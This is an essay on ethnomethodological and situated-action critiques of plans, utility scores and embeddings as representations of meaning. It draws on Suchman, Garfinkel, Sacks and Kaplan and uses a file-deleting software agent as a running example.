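# Situated-action and ethnomethodological critiques of representing meaning with numbers and vectors

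## What is being criticised, and by whom?

The situated-action and ethnomethodological critiques are arguments, mostly from sociology and anthropology, about how people understand one another. The critics reject the idea that what a person means or wants is fully formed before the occasion arises, so that someone could write it down in a formal notation and pass it to another person or a machine. They argue that people settle what a remark or an action means as they go along, using whatever the situation offers, such as the objects in view, the previous remark and the chance to ask again. They developed these arguments between the 1950s and the 1980s to criticise accounts based on social rules, lists of background facts and plans. Designers of computer systems now also represent wants and meanings as numbers, and it is an open question how far the older arguments apply to these representations.

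Suppose a person types "clear the temporary files" to a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf. Temporary files are files that other programs write for their own short-term use, such as cached web pages, installation leftovers and recovery copies of unsaved documents. Nobody would miss most of these, but the person could miss a recovery copy, or a folder of holiday photographs that they once named "temp". The request leaves open which files count, how old they should be and whether deletion should be final. This is usually called underspecification, meaning that the speaker has left details open and may or may not care about them.

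### The request as a plan, a score and a vector

A plan represents the request as a goal together with the steps that will reach it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, describes the model of action behind this notation, which most artificial intelligence researchers of the time shared. Acting, on this model, is a kind of problem solving, in which the actor looks for a path from the present state of things to a desired one. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the actor can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. In one line:

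s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, where pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every step aᵢ, and G ⊆ sₙ

Each s is a state of the computer, written as a list of facts. The step aᵢ turns state sᵢ₋₁ into state sᵢ, and pre(aᵢ) lists the facts the step requires. G is the goal, here the single fact that the temporary folder is empty. ⊆ means that every fact in the list on the left is also in the list on the right.

Suchman's example is STRIPS, an early program that steered a robot named Shakey through a series of rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. It picked out actions that would achieve the goal, then treated the preconditions of those actions as new goals, until the chain reached the robot's starting state. A file-clearing agent on the same design would start from the empty folder and select deletion as the action that achieves it. Because deletion requires that no program has the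 files open, closing the programs would become a subgoal. The resulting plan is valid, but it may destroy an hour of the person's unsaved work, because G contains no fact about unsaved work.

A scalar model drops the steps and puts one number on each outcome. The agent then chooses by this rule:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action open to the agent, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's score, or utility. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its score and adds up the results; a* is the action with the highest total. A designer might give 10 to an empty folder with nothing lost, 0 to leaving everything alone, and −500 to losing the only copy of a letter. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, uses a similar number called a reward. The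 system receives rewards as it acts, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects a high total. Scores can express trade-offs that the goal G alone cannot, since a small chance of a large loss can outweigh a nearly certain small gain. But somebody has to supply the numbers, and two quite different outcomes with the same score count equally in the agent's choice.

A vector model keeps several numbers apart, in a fixed order. In the simplest case the vector is a feature list. For each file it might hold the age in days, the size, a 1 or 0 for whether a program has the file open, and a 1 or 0 for whether another copy exists. A designer chose each of these entries and can explain what it stands for. An embedding is a vector of a different sort, which a training procedure derives from patterns of word use in a large body of text, and which stands for a word or passage inside a language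 model. It may have thousands of entries, and a single entry usually has no name. What matters is how two embeddings lie relative to each other, and a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The letters u and v stand for the two vectors, u₁ is the first entry of u, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An agent could embed the request and a description of each available command, then run the command with the highest cosine. "Delete cached data" would presumably have a higher cosine than "clear the calendar", although the second shares a word with the request. A cosine only measures resemblance, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing an action based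 on resemblance. Often that rule is itself a scalar model, which multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds the products to produce a score.

Any of these can serve as a specification, which is a statement of what a system should do, whether in a formal language, as a reward function or in ordinary words. The typed request is already a specification in ordinary words, but designers have good reasons to want one they can compute with. A program can compare thousands of candidate actions against a goal or a score before it carries out any of them, and it can check the result afterwards. If the system learns, its training procedure needs a quantity to increase, so someone has to turn "do what she would have wanted" into a quantity. Two engineers who disagree about whether the agent behaved correctly can run the same test and get the same answer. Suchman acknowledges the appeal of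 plans. She writes that their properties suit them so well to building computational models that the analysis of plans had effectively become the study of action in cognitive science, the field that studies thinking partly by simulating it.

### Where the critics come from

Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011) founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their activities intelligible to one another. According to vom Lehn's *Ethnomethodology* (2017), he wrote his doctorate at Harvard with Talcott Parsons, a leading theorist of social order, while regularly meeting the philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schütz in New York, and came to think that neither man's theory could show how people organise everyday life in practice. He introduced the name of his field in 1954, in a conference paper about jurors with Saul Mendlovitz. They asked how people sitting in a room make their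 talk recognisable, to themselves and others, as a jury's deliberation. Garfinkel joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) the same year and published his best-known book, *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, in 1967.

Garfinkel's opponents were sociologists who held that norms and conventions determine what people do. He replied that rules are too general to do this. In one of his cases, coders sorted records into categories according to written instructions. Vom Lehn reports that their decisions often rested on ad hoc considerations that the instructions did not contain. Burns (2015), in *Harold Garfinkel*, credits him and his students with dissolving the supposed gap between common sense and professional reasoning. The coders are a fair example, since they produced scientific data using the ordinary judgement that the instructions were meant to replace. A similar problem arises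 for the file-clearing agent when its feature list has an entry for "temporary" and someone has to decide whether the folder of photographs gets a 1 or a 0.

Conversation analysts study recorded interaction turn by turn to find how participants organise it. The field grew out of ethnomethodology in the 1960s. Its founder, Harvey Sacks (1935–1975), began with tapes of calls to a suicide counselling line in Los Angeles. He published little, and much of his work survives as lectures. His close collaborator Emanuel Schegloff explains in the *Introduction* to the collected edition that Sacks gave most of them to sociology classes at UCLA and then, from autumn 1968, at UC Irvine, and that Gail Jefferson transcribed nearly all of them from tape. After Sacks died in a car accident, Schegloff and Jefferson carried on the field.

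Conversation analysts challenged linguists by choosing to study recordings of real speech. Linguists had generally avoided such recordings because, according to Suchman, they took the hesitations and restarts for defective performance. Conversation analysts found order in those details. They also treat the speakers as the first analysts of the talk, since each speaker has to show the others how he or she understood what came before. An analyst would study a request such as "clear the temporary files" by looking at what the other party did next and whether the person who made the request objected, rather than by asking what the phrase means in general.

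Lucy Suchman (born 1951) applied both traditions to computers. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls her book a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. It began as an anthropology dissertation, based on a study at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which she submitted to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984. Xerox issued the text as a report in 1985. It came out as a book in 1987, and a revised edition appeared in 2007, by which time she had moved to Lancaster University. Suchman studied people trying to use a large photocopier with a computer-based help system. The system's designers had built it on the planning model and meant it to act as an expert on the machine.

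Situated action is Suchman's term for action as people carry it out in particular circumstances and adapt it to them. In her view, all action is situated, including following a plan, so the term does not refer to a separate, improvised kind of behaviour. She presented the idea more as a reformulation of the problem and a research programme than as a finished theory, which matters when formal theorists ask what her alternative predicts.

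### Three complaints that sound alike

Someone who objects that a plan, a score or a vector "does not capture" what a person means could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest criticism is that the representation omits something. For example, G contains no fact about unsaved work, and the feature list has no entry for sentimental value. Every representation omits something, often harmlessly. Suchman herself compares plans to maps, which can leave out detail because the traveller will also have the terrain in front of her. Where an omission does harm, the designer can resolve the complaint by adding the missing item.

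A much stronger claim is that no representation of that kind could suffice, however many items the designer adds. Suchman comes closest to it when she discusses attempts to list the background knowledge behind everyday actions. She objects that such a list can go on indefinitely, so someone has to decide what to include, and that researchers had found no rules for deciding this that did not depend on further ad hoc judgement. She treats the sheer number of items as a practical difficulty that could be overcome in time. Her argument offers a record of failure up to 1985 and a reason to expect more failures, which falls short of a proof. It also concerns lists that people write by hand, and a sceptic may fairly ask whether the same reason applies to vectors that a machine derives from text without anyone deciding what to include.

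Suchman most directly states the position that representations can be useful without explaining understanding. She argues that plans neither determine the course of an action nor adequately reconstruct it afterwards, and that this is of no interest for practical purposes but crucial for a science of action. In a later remark that appears in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she again says that plans are "useful in all sorts of ways" but that a person using a plan "must actively bring it to bear" on the circumstances at hand. Applied to the scalar model, her point would be that an agent with well-chosen scores may spare the unsaved letter every time, but the −500 is there because a designer already understood what losing a letter means to somebody, and the formula does not explain how the designer understood it.

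If an agent handled such requests correctly for years, with people it had never dealt with before, that would be strong evidence against the claim that no such representation could suffice. It would have almost no bearing on the claim about explanation, which already allows that the representation works. A single deleted photograph, by itself, shows only an omission. One can consistently think that Suchman was right about explanation and that engineers can build specifications good enough for nearly every purpose.

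Garfinkel wrote about norms and coding instructions, Sacks about recorded talk, and Suchman about plans and the programs that executed them. Applying their arguments to reward functions and embeddings is partly an extension by later writers. The extension to reward functions is smaller, because Suchman already rejected the picture of an actor who chooses among alternative courses of action by their anticipated consequences, which is the scalar model without the numbers. She also observed that people often discover what they want only after they have come across it. Embeddings require a larger extension. Ethnomethodologists did object, as vom Lehn notes, to treating meaning as a stable property of words, and that objection applies to a vector that stays the same wherever the word occurs. But current language models compute a new vector for a word from the text around it, so anyone who turns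 the objection against them has to argue that surrounding text is not the kind of context Garfinkel had in mind.

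## Why does what words mean depend on the occasion?

Some words refer to different things on different occasions. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, "here" to where the speaker is and "now" to the time of speaking. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called such expressions indexical in a 1954 article, in which he compared three sentences. Almost any adult who speaks English understands "Ice floats on water" without knowing who said it or when. To know what someone is claiming by saying "It's raining", a listener needs to know the place and time. For "I am hungry", the listener needs to know the speaker and the time. Bar-Hillel guessed that more than nine in ten of the declarative sentences people produce are indexical.

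Ethnomethodologists call the dependence of an expression's sense on the occasion of its use "indexicality". Philosophers and social scientists mostly saw it as a limited problem that they could solve by replacing indexical words, such as "I", with names and dates. For example, "I am hungry" becomes "Anna Weber is hungry at noon on 3 May", which anyone can check. Ethnomethodologists doubt that this solution works.

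Garfinkel and Sacks (1970), in *On formal structures of practical action*, extended the idea well beyond words like "I" and "here". One of their examples is a maxim of their own profession, that the objective reality of social facts is sociology's fundamental principle. Depending on the occasion, they observe, sociologists hear this as a definition of their work, a slogan, a boast, a sales pitch or a limit on what they may study. People who know the occasion can tell which is meant, but not from the sentence alone. Garfinkel also wrote of indexical actions. A raised hand, for instance, can be a vote, a greeting or a bid to speak.

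A semanticist, who studies the meanings of words and sentences, would object that the maxim makes the same claim every time, and only what the speaker is doing by making it varies. This distinction is fair and weakens the maxim as evidence about the meaning of words, but it matters less to someone who has to respond. "Clear the temporary files" may be an order when the owner of a computer types it and an example when it appears in a manual, and an agent that reads both needs to know which one to obey.

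### Writing down what was understood

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) describes asking students to write down what was said in an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet and what the speakers understood they were talking about on the right. One student reported telling his wife that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter "without being picked up". On the right he explained that Dana was their four-year-old son, whom he was bringing home from nursery school, and that until then someone had always had to lift the boy up to the meter. A stranger who heard only the remark might have thought Dana was an adult who had avoided arrest.

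His wife replied by asking whether he had taken Dana to the record store, a question that looks like a change of subject without the right-hand column. She inferred from the penny that her husband had stopped somewhere with the boy. She knew he had been to the record store and wanted to know whether he had gone before or after collecting Dana. He answered that he had taken Dana to the shoe repair shop, where he bought new laces, and she told him that his loafers badly needed heels.

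The couple understood many things that neither mentioned. They also treated each remark as evidence of what they already supposed the other had in mind, and used that supposition to interpret the remark. Garfinkel calls this the documentary method of interpretation. Each was also willing to wait for a later remark to clarify an earlier one.

Garfinkel concludes from this that common understanding cannot be "a measured amount of shared agreement", even if a researcher could overcome every practical difficulty of measuring it. This is a direct objection to using a number, although the number measures overlap between people and is unrelated to rewards or embeddings. He objects because a measure of overlap compares two finished sets of beliefs, whereas the husband and wife were still establishing what they were talking about as they talked. He contrasts their conversation with a listener who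 consults entries coded in advance on a memory drum, a storage device in early computers, and selects one under conditions decided beforehand. An agent that matches each typed request to a fixed list of commands works roughly this way.

In the opening chapter of the book, Garfinkel recounts that his students filled in the left column easily but found the right column, which was longer, much harder. As he pressed them for greater accuracy and clarity, the work became more and more laborious. Finally he told them to assume that he would know what the couple had talked about only from reading literally what the students had written, and they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. He thought the writing itself enlarged the task, because whatever they wrote to clear up one point raised further points that needed clearing up, so more time or paper would not have let them expand the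 spoken words in full.

Someone who tries to give fully explicit instructions for clearing temporary files will find that each explanation uses words that also need explaining. She might say that temporary files are ones nobody needs any more. If the reader asks what "needs" means, she can say that somebody would lose real work or feel regret if a needed file were deleted. The reader can then ask how much work counts as real, and whose regret matters.

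The meaning of any ordinary expression depends partly on circumstances that the expression does not state, and any statement of those circumstances is also made of ordinary expressions. This creates a regress, so no series of explanations, however long, will end in one that a reader could understand without relying on something unstated.

The conclusion is sound if the premises are, but it rules out only complete explicitness for a reader with no background, and nobody writes for such a reader. The words "our four-year-old son" would satisfy most people. The exercise is also weak evidence, because Garfinkel set the standard that the students failed to meet and gives no record of their successive drafts. A formal notation also stops the regress in one sense. A program that has to delete files more than 30 days old can compare two dates without interpreting the word "old". But the person who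 wrote the rule has to judge whether 30 days is what she had in mind, and whether it still is when the program finds a letter she began in the spring.

Garfinkel and Sacks thought that professional sociologists had set themselves the students' assignment. They called this constructive analysis, the attempt to replace indexical expressions with objective ones, and said the task was endless. The practices they list under this heading include model building and cost-benefit analysis, so the criticism extends easily to scalar models. To get results despite the difficulty, they say, researchers turn the actual expressions into idealised ones, analyse the structure of these, and then attribute the findings to the actual expressions with a few modest caveats. This criticism is reasonable if only the caveats connect the idealised expressions to the actual ones, but it is weaker against a researcher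 who tests the idealised version on real talk.

### Why speakers need the vagueness

Ordinary conversation mostly goes smoothly, even if people can never be completely explicit. In *Machine Down*, a study of Garfinkel's early work with chatbots, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) explain that Garfinkel and Sacks treated indexicality as a resource that people use to make sense, while others had treated it as a problem to solve. For example, the wife could ask about the record store in a few plain words because she could count on her husband to connect her question with the penny, the meter and the drive home. Another couple could use the same words on another day for a different purpose.

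Garfinkel argued that people also insist on speaking this way. He had students ask friends and acquaintances to clarify commonplace remarks, without hinting that the request was unusual. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters. One woman told a member of her car pool that she had had a flat tyre. When the student asked what she meant, she seemed briefly stunned, then answered angrily that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. A man who had waved and said "How are you?" turned red when the student asked whether he meant health, finances or peace of mind. He said he had only been trying to be polite and did not care how the student was. Garfinkel took these reactions to show that vagueness is a sanctioned feature of talk. People expect a competent listener to see what they mean, and they object when asked to spell it out.

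Garfinkel selected these excerpts as typical, and the anger in them could have another cause, since people asked such questions may well suspect mockery. He does not compare these questions with requests for clarification that had an obvious point. Some of the reports suggest that people will tolerate some questioning. One husband, asked by his wife whether he was physically or mentally tired, said "physically, mainly" and told her not to be so technical only when she went on to muscles and bones. A fiancée answered in good faith for a minute and a half before she asked what was going on. An agent could therefore probably ask whether "temporary" covers the folder of photographs, but it would soon be unwelcome if it queried every word.

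Garfinkel also claims that the events people talk about have a "fringe" of details that remain open, and that this openness is part of what the speakers intend. If he is right, the person making the request may have no complete version of it in her head for an engineer to uncover. She may never have considered recovery copies at all. A designer who adds that detail to the specification is making a decision for her, good or bad, and it would be misleading to call the result a more accurate record of what she meant.

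Rules and agreements depend on the same tolerance. Garfinkel held that every agreement carries an unstated "et cetera" clause, which provides for cases that nobody listed. His model case was the contract, even though the parties to a contract try harder than most people to be complete. Suppose two flatmates agree that whoever cooks does not have to wash up, and one evening one of them reheats a takeaway. They will probably decide whether reheating counts as cooking and then treat the answer as what they had agreed all along, rather than conclude that their agreement does not cover that evening. They could add a sentence about takeaways, but they would still have to decide whether making a sandwich counts. When lawyers write "reasonable" into a contract, they make the need for judgement explicit, but someone still has to judge what is reasonable.

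This does not let either flatmate read the rule however she likes. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, participants may adapt a rule as they go along, but everyone has to accept the change and act on it. They may also decide to let a borderline case pass. The coders in Garfinkel's study relied on the same unstated provision when they went beyond their written instructions to sort records. A program that deletes everything in a folder named "temp" applies its rule without this provision, so it would also delete any holiday photographs stored there. A colleague given the same instruction would stop at the photographs and expect the owner to agree that the instruction had never covered them.

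Philip Agre, who trained as an artificial intelligence researcher and later became a critic of the field, drew his view of context from Garfinkel. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Agre argued in 1997 that context is better treated as something participants achieve, and that it keeps changing as they interact. Designers usually picture it as a setting that exists before anyone speaks and that a system can look up to remove ambiguity. The shoe repair shop was not part of the context when the husband mentioned the penny. It became relevant because his wife's question called for an answer that mentioned it. His answer then made his loafers relevant too.

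### Can a formal theory include the occasion?

Semanticists have a strong reply, which the philosopher David Kaplan worked out in *Demonstratives*, a text that circulated in the 1970s and appeared in print in 1989. Kaplan separates two things that the word "meaning" runs together. An expression's character is its standing meaning, which a speaker of the language knows and which stays the same on every occasion. Its content is what it contributes to the claim that someone makes by using it on a particular occasion. The character is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input:

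character(e) : context → content

Here e is an expression and a context supplies at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, meaning a complete way things might be. The character of "I" assigns to each context the speaker in it. For a whole sentence:

content("I am hungry", c) = the claim that speaker(c) is hungry at time(c)

If Anna and Ben both say "I am hungry", the character is the same but the contents differ, since one claim is about Anna and the other about Ben. If Ben says "You are hungry" to Anna just as she says "I am hungry", the characters differ but the content is the same. Kaplan can also explain why nobody can ordinarily say "I am here now" falsely, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. The sentence's character yields a true claim in every context, but those claims are not necessary truths.

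On this account, an expression can depend on the occasion and still have a fixed meaning that one can write down, since the dependence is itself regular. A sociologist who points out that "here" refers to different places has described the function and has not refuted it. Other semanticists have extended the method to words that Kaplan did not treat as indexical. "Tall" needs a standard of height from the context, and "everyone" needs a group of people. The request to the file-clearing agent might come out as:

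content("clear the temporary files", c) = delete every file f in D(c) with age(f) > θ(c)

D(c) is the set of files under discussion in context c, and θ(c) is the maximum age at which a file still counts as current. The same formula covers a cautious user and a careless one because the values differ between their contexts.

One objection is that the list of such values may have no end. A file's age matters, but it may also matter whether a copy exists, whether a program has the file open, or whether the folder contains recordings left by someone who died last year. Semanticists raised this problem themselves. In 1970, David Lewis proposed that a formal theory should list coordinates such as time, place, speaker, audience and previous discourse. Max Cresswell objected that a request for another drink would then require a coordinate for previous drinks. Lewis accepted the point and gave up the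 list in a 1980 paper. He proposed instead that a context is a location in a possible world where someone speaks, and that it has countless features, any of which may matter.

A formal treatment is therefore still possible even though the list is open-ended. A function can be perfectly definite even if nobody could list all its inputs, as with addition. The rejoinder does count against a specification with a fixed set of fields, drawn up in advance, that is supposed to contain everything relevant. Lewis avoids that objection by making the entire situation the input, but his theory then tells us only that some features determine the content, not which ones. In the formula for the agent, all the difficulty is now inside D and θ. Kaplan could accept this without embarrassment, because he was explaining what a sentence expresses in a given context, not how a listener works out which context she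 is in. Garfinkel studied what people do to work that out. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once these two questions are separated.

Garfinkel's point about time is harder to accommodate. Kaplan's function takes a context that is already settled when the speaker speaks. If a later remark can settle what an earlier one meant, as Garfinkel believed the couple's remarks did, the theorist must either include the future conversation in the context or hold that the content was fixed from the start and the listener only discovered it later. On the first option, no listener has access to the input when it is time to reply. The second is plausible for the wife's question about the record store, since she knew what she was asking, but less plausible for the recovery copies, because the person had no view about them until the agent raised them.

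### The objection that the theory of meaning is mistaken

Some sociologists objected to the idea of indexicality itself. Phillips argued in *Sociology* in 1978 that the idea, at least in some of its statements, rests on a familiar and probably false account of meaning, in which what a word means is bound up with the experience of the person who uses it. Experience never gives anyone certain knowledge, so a sceptic can always doubt whether two people mean the same thing, and understanding then looks like a problem that they have to keep solving. According to Phillips, philosophers who base all knowledge on sense experience had reached much the same problem from the same assumption. On this argument, the practices by which people supposedly remedy indexicality would solve a problem that the theory had created.

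Phillips used this to dispute the philosophical ancestry that ethnomethodologists had claimed. Coulter (1973), in *Language and the conceptualization of meaning*, had set the later Ludwig Wittgenstein's approach to meaning against formalised semantics. Wittgenstein taught people to look at how a word is used, and he rejected the idea that a private experience gives a word its meaning. Phillips argued that Garfinkel's view resembles the theories Wittgenstein attacked. He accepted that ethnomethodologists had discovered new things about social life, but thought that these discoveries owed little to the theory and that indexicality could not support a criticism of orthodox sociology.

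Heritage (1978) replied in the same issue with *Aspects of the flexibilities of natural language use*. He denied that ethnomethodologists start from scepticism or from the belief that every situation is unique. He said they are interested in the indefiniteness of the resources people have for describing things, and argued that Garfinkel and Wittgenstein agree on this. Heritage conceded that indefiniteness seldom causes practical difficulty, but thought a theorist must assume it to explain how people apply words to new cases, how two conflicting descriptions can both fit one event, and how languages change. He thought a theory with a finite set of rules would make these things unintelligible. He also rejected the separation of knowledge of language from knowledge of the world, on which such theories usually depend.

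Phillips has some support in the texts. Garfinkel and Sacks write that practical reasoning about social life, by lay people as well as professionals, seeks to remedy the indexical properties of talk, which sounds as though everyone faces a standing problem. The regress is also open to Phillips's objection if one takes it to show that nobody ever quite knows what anybody means, but it doesn't require that reading. The husband understood his wife's question, and Garfinkel never suggests otherwise. The students failed to produce a text that would replace their understanding, and one can accept this without any theory about private experience. Heritage's version claims less and is easier to defend. It gives a reason to expect that a finite list of rules for "temporary" will eventually sort a file wrongly, but leaves open how often that will happen.

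## How do people reach understanding and repair it?

The husband and wife who talked about the parking meter each assumed, correctly, that the other's remarks had a point. Garfinkel also wanted to know what people do with remarks that have no point. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), written for a 1959 congress and published in full only after his death, describes an experiment in which students asked for advice and received random answers.

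### The counsellor experiment

The experiment examined the documentary method of interpretation, which the couple had used on each other's remarks. The name is Garfinkel's borrowing from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, for treating a remark as a "document" of a pattern behind it, such as the speaker's opinion. In ordinary conversation it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the listener supplies, because the speaker usually has an opinion. Garfinkel therefore used remarks with no opinion behind them, to see whether the listener would find one anyway.

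He recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a man in the next room, whom the experimenters had falsely introduced as a trainee counsellor. The student then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the line, recorded some comments alone, then plugged it back in and asked the next question. Half the answers were yes and half were no, in an order the experimenters had set beforehand with a table of random numbers.

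Garfinkel prints two of the sessions in full. One student was Jewish, was dating a girl who was not, and thought his father disapproved. The other was behind in his physics degree and wondered about switching to mathematics. Both heard the same answers to their first nine questions: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The first student learned from these that he should talk to his father and should not ask the girl to change her religion. The second learned that he should study in the campus library and would not get his physics degree.

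The first student's ninth question was whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about the difference in religion or let them believe that the family had always held one faith. The counsellor said, "My answer is no," which does not answer an either-or question. The student heard the "no" as a rejection of the second option and said he rather agreed. He explained that the children would find out and feel that their parents had been hiding something.

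Contradictions did not stop the students either. The physics student heard early on that he could get his degree and improve his study habits. When a later "no" seemed to rule out better study habits, he asked whether, in that case, the counsellor still thought he could get the degree. The next "no" then sounded like a reasoned change of mind. Garfinkel reports that students who met a contradiction might decide that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, or that they had worded the question badly. They also attributed their own thoughts to the counsellor. When the physics student asked if he should come to school every night after supper to study and heard "no", he told the tape recorder that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.

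Some students suspected a trick, but they did not usually realize that the answers had nothing to do with their questions. They took each answer as further evidence of deception, so they were still reading documentarily, only with a different underlying pattern. Their suspicion tended to fade when an answer made sense, particularly if it matched what they already wanted to do.

Garfinkel studied only ten students, and he writes that they "typically" or "sometimes" did something without saying how many did. He describes no control group, such as students who heard a real counsellor's answers or who knew that the answers were random. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the students' satisfaction came simply from thinking aloud about a problem. The format also made the task easy, since a bare "no" to a sensible question nearly always makes sense. Garfinkel called the experiment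 a demonstration that exaggerated the method to make it visible. It shows that a listener can find a consistent adviser where there is none, but not how much of the sense a listener supplies when the other person really is answering.

### ELIZA and LYRIC

A few years later, computers gave Garfinkel a new version of the silent partner. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and assembled a reply according to a separate script. With the best-known script, DOCTOR, the word "mother" prompted a question about the user's family, and a sentence without any keyword got a reply like "Please go on". The script imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient lead. This was a clever choice because, as Weizenbaum pointed out, a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will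 assume that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

Some users believed that ELIZA understood them, and even office staff who knew it was a program wanted time alone with it. This surprised Weizenbaum, who wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Garfinkel had less reason for surprise, because he had been running yes–no experiments since 1946. Eisenmann and colleagues reconstruct from his archive how he worked on ELIZA with Weizenbaum's collaborators while he was at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. The program suited him because he could look up exactly what it did with any sentence, so any further sense in the exchange must have come from the user. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that ELIZA supplies only half of each exchange. He compared the user to the second violinist in a duet, without whom nobody can understand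 the first part.

Garfinkel explained why users found these exchanges meaningful by starting from what he called trust conditions. People who talk to each other assume that they are all following the same rules and that the others are competent, until shown otherwise. ELIZA's users made the same assumptions about the program. Since it did not do its share of the work, they had to do more than usual, and Garfinkel thought this extra work made them feel more involved in the conversation and more satisfied with it. Eisenmann and colleagues connect this with his earlier finding that people were often more satisfied with random answers. However, the 1959 paper contains no comparison that would show people were more satisfied, so the link between effort and satisfaction is still a hypothesis.

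At UCLA in 1969, Garfinkel and his student William Korn tried to make LYRIC fail, a program that others had built to teach physics and mathematics. They did this because a breakdown shows what people take for granted when things go well. In one run Garfinkel typed little except "uh", "well" and rows of dots. LYRIC's replies included a statement that it understood perfectly and a question about whether he had always felt that way, and the run ended with the message "machine down". A human listener would probably have waited, or asked if something was wrong. Korn fed the program the words of a Beatles song and wrote a script that answered any sentence containing "my" with "Your what?"

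In a 1966 grant proposal, Garfinkel suggested that researchers could tell some users their partner was a person and others that it was a machine. This would have supplied the comparison that the counsellor experiment lacked. But the archive holds only fifteen LYRIC runs, which probably stopped when a funding application failed. Trials by researchers trying to cause trouble also reveal little about why ordinary users were content.

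Weizenbaum thought the users were mistaken. Garfinkel thought the meaning they found was real, because they had produced it the way people always do. Both were partly right. The physics student did form a view of his prospects during the session, and it may have been sensible. But he also believed that a counsellor had considered his case and advised him to leave university. That belief was false, however he came to hold it, and he might have acted on it.

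### How turns show understanding

The physics student unplugged the line before telling the tape recorder what the counsellor had "said". A real counsellor who heard that comment could have objected that he had only meant "not every night". The experiment's design prevented such objections, but in most conversations people can make them every few seconds.

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn Taking for Conversation*, describe how people manage to talk one after another without a chairman. Speakers build their turns from units, which may be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end before it gets there. At each point where the turn could be complete, the following rules apply in order:

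1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by asking her a question, that person speaks next.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the next possible end.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are planning a dinner. If Anna asks, "Ben, could you bring a salad?", Ben should speak next. If she says only that they still need a salad, Carla may offer to make one, and if both of them stay quiet, Anna may add that bread would do. A rule can affect what people do even when nobody is using it. If Anna wants to pick Ben as the next speaker, she has to do so before her sentence could be over, because otherwise Carla may come in first. These rules describe regularities in recorded talk, and conversation analysts do not assume that speakers could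 recite them. The rules let participants settle who speaks, and about what, as they go along, whereas the format of a formal debate fixes much of this in advance.

A listener may have to speak at any point where the turn could end, so she has a reason to follow it closely. What she says next will show how she took it. If Anna says "It's cold in here" and Ben gets up to close the window, he has treated her remark as a request. If he answers that the heating has broken down, he has treated it as a question about the cause, or at least as a complaint. In the third turn, Anna can correct him by telling him to leave the window open, because she was only going to offer him a jumper. If she thanks him instead, he can reasonably suppose that he understood her. Eisenmann and colleagues report that Sacks went further and held that a next turn can change the meaning of the one before. Anna may have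 had no request in mind, yet be content to let her remark count as one.

This gives researchers evidence about understanding without having to ask people what they were thinking, and the participants have the same evidence when they need it. After ten minutes of directions, a listener who repeats the last three turnings gives stronger, though still partial, evidence of understanding than one who only claims it by replying "right".

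### Who notices the trouble, and who fixes it

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks described these in a 1977 paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. Schegloff explains in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that they chose "repair" over "correction" because the trouble need not involve a mistake. For example, a speaker may be unable to think of a name, or a passing lorry may drown out a clear sentence. Sacks and Schegloff wrote that "all talk is repairable" in a manuscript of the early 1970s.

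One person may start a repair and leave someone else to finish it. This gives four types, which the invented exchanges below illustrate. In each, the trouble lies in something Anna says.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Anna says, "I'll ring on Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday." |
| Anna | Ben | Anna says, "I met the man with the greyhound, what's he called?" and Ben says, "Mr Lowe." |
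| Ben | Anna | Anna says, "She's moved to Leeds." Ben asks, "Who has?" and Anna says, "Priya." |
| Ben | Ben | Anna says, "The train's at six," and Ben says, "Half past six." |

Speakers complete most repairs to their own talk. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" refers to how turns are organised, not what anyone wants. The speaker gets the first opportunities, during her turn and just after it could have ended. According to Schegloff's *Third turn repair*, when someone else starts a repair, they almost always do so in the next turn, by which time the speaker has often fixed the problem. If the other person then only asks a question such as "Who has?", the speaker gets another opportunity to make the repair.

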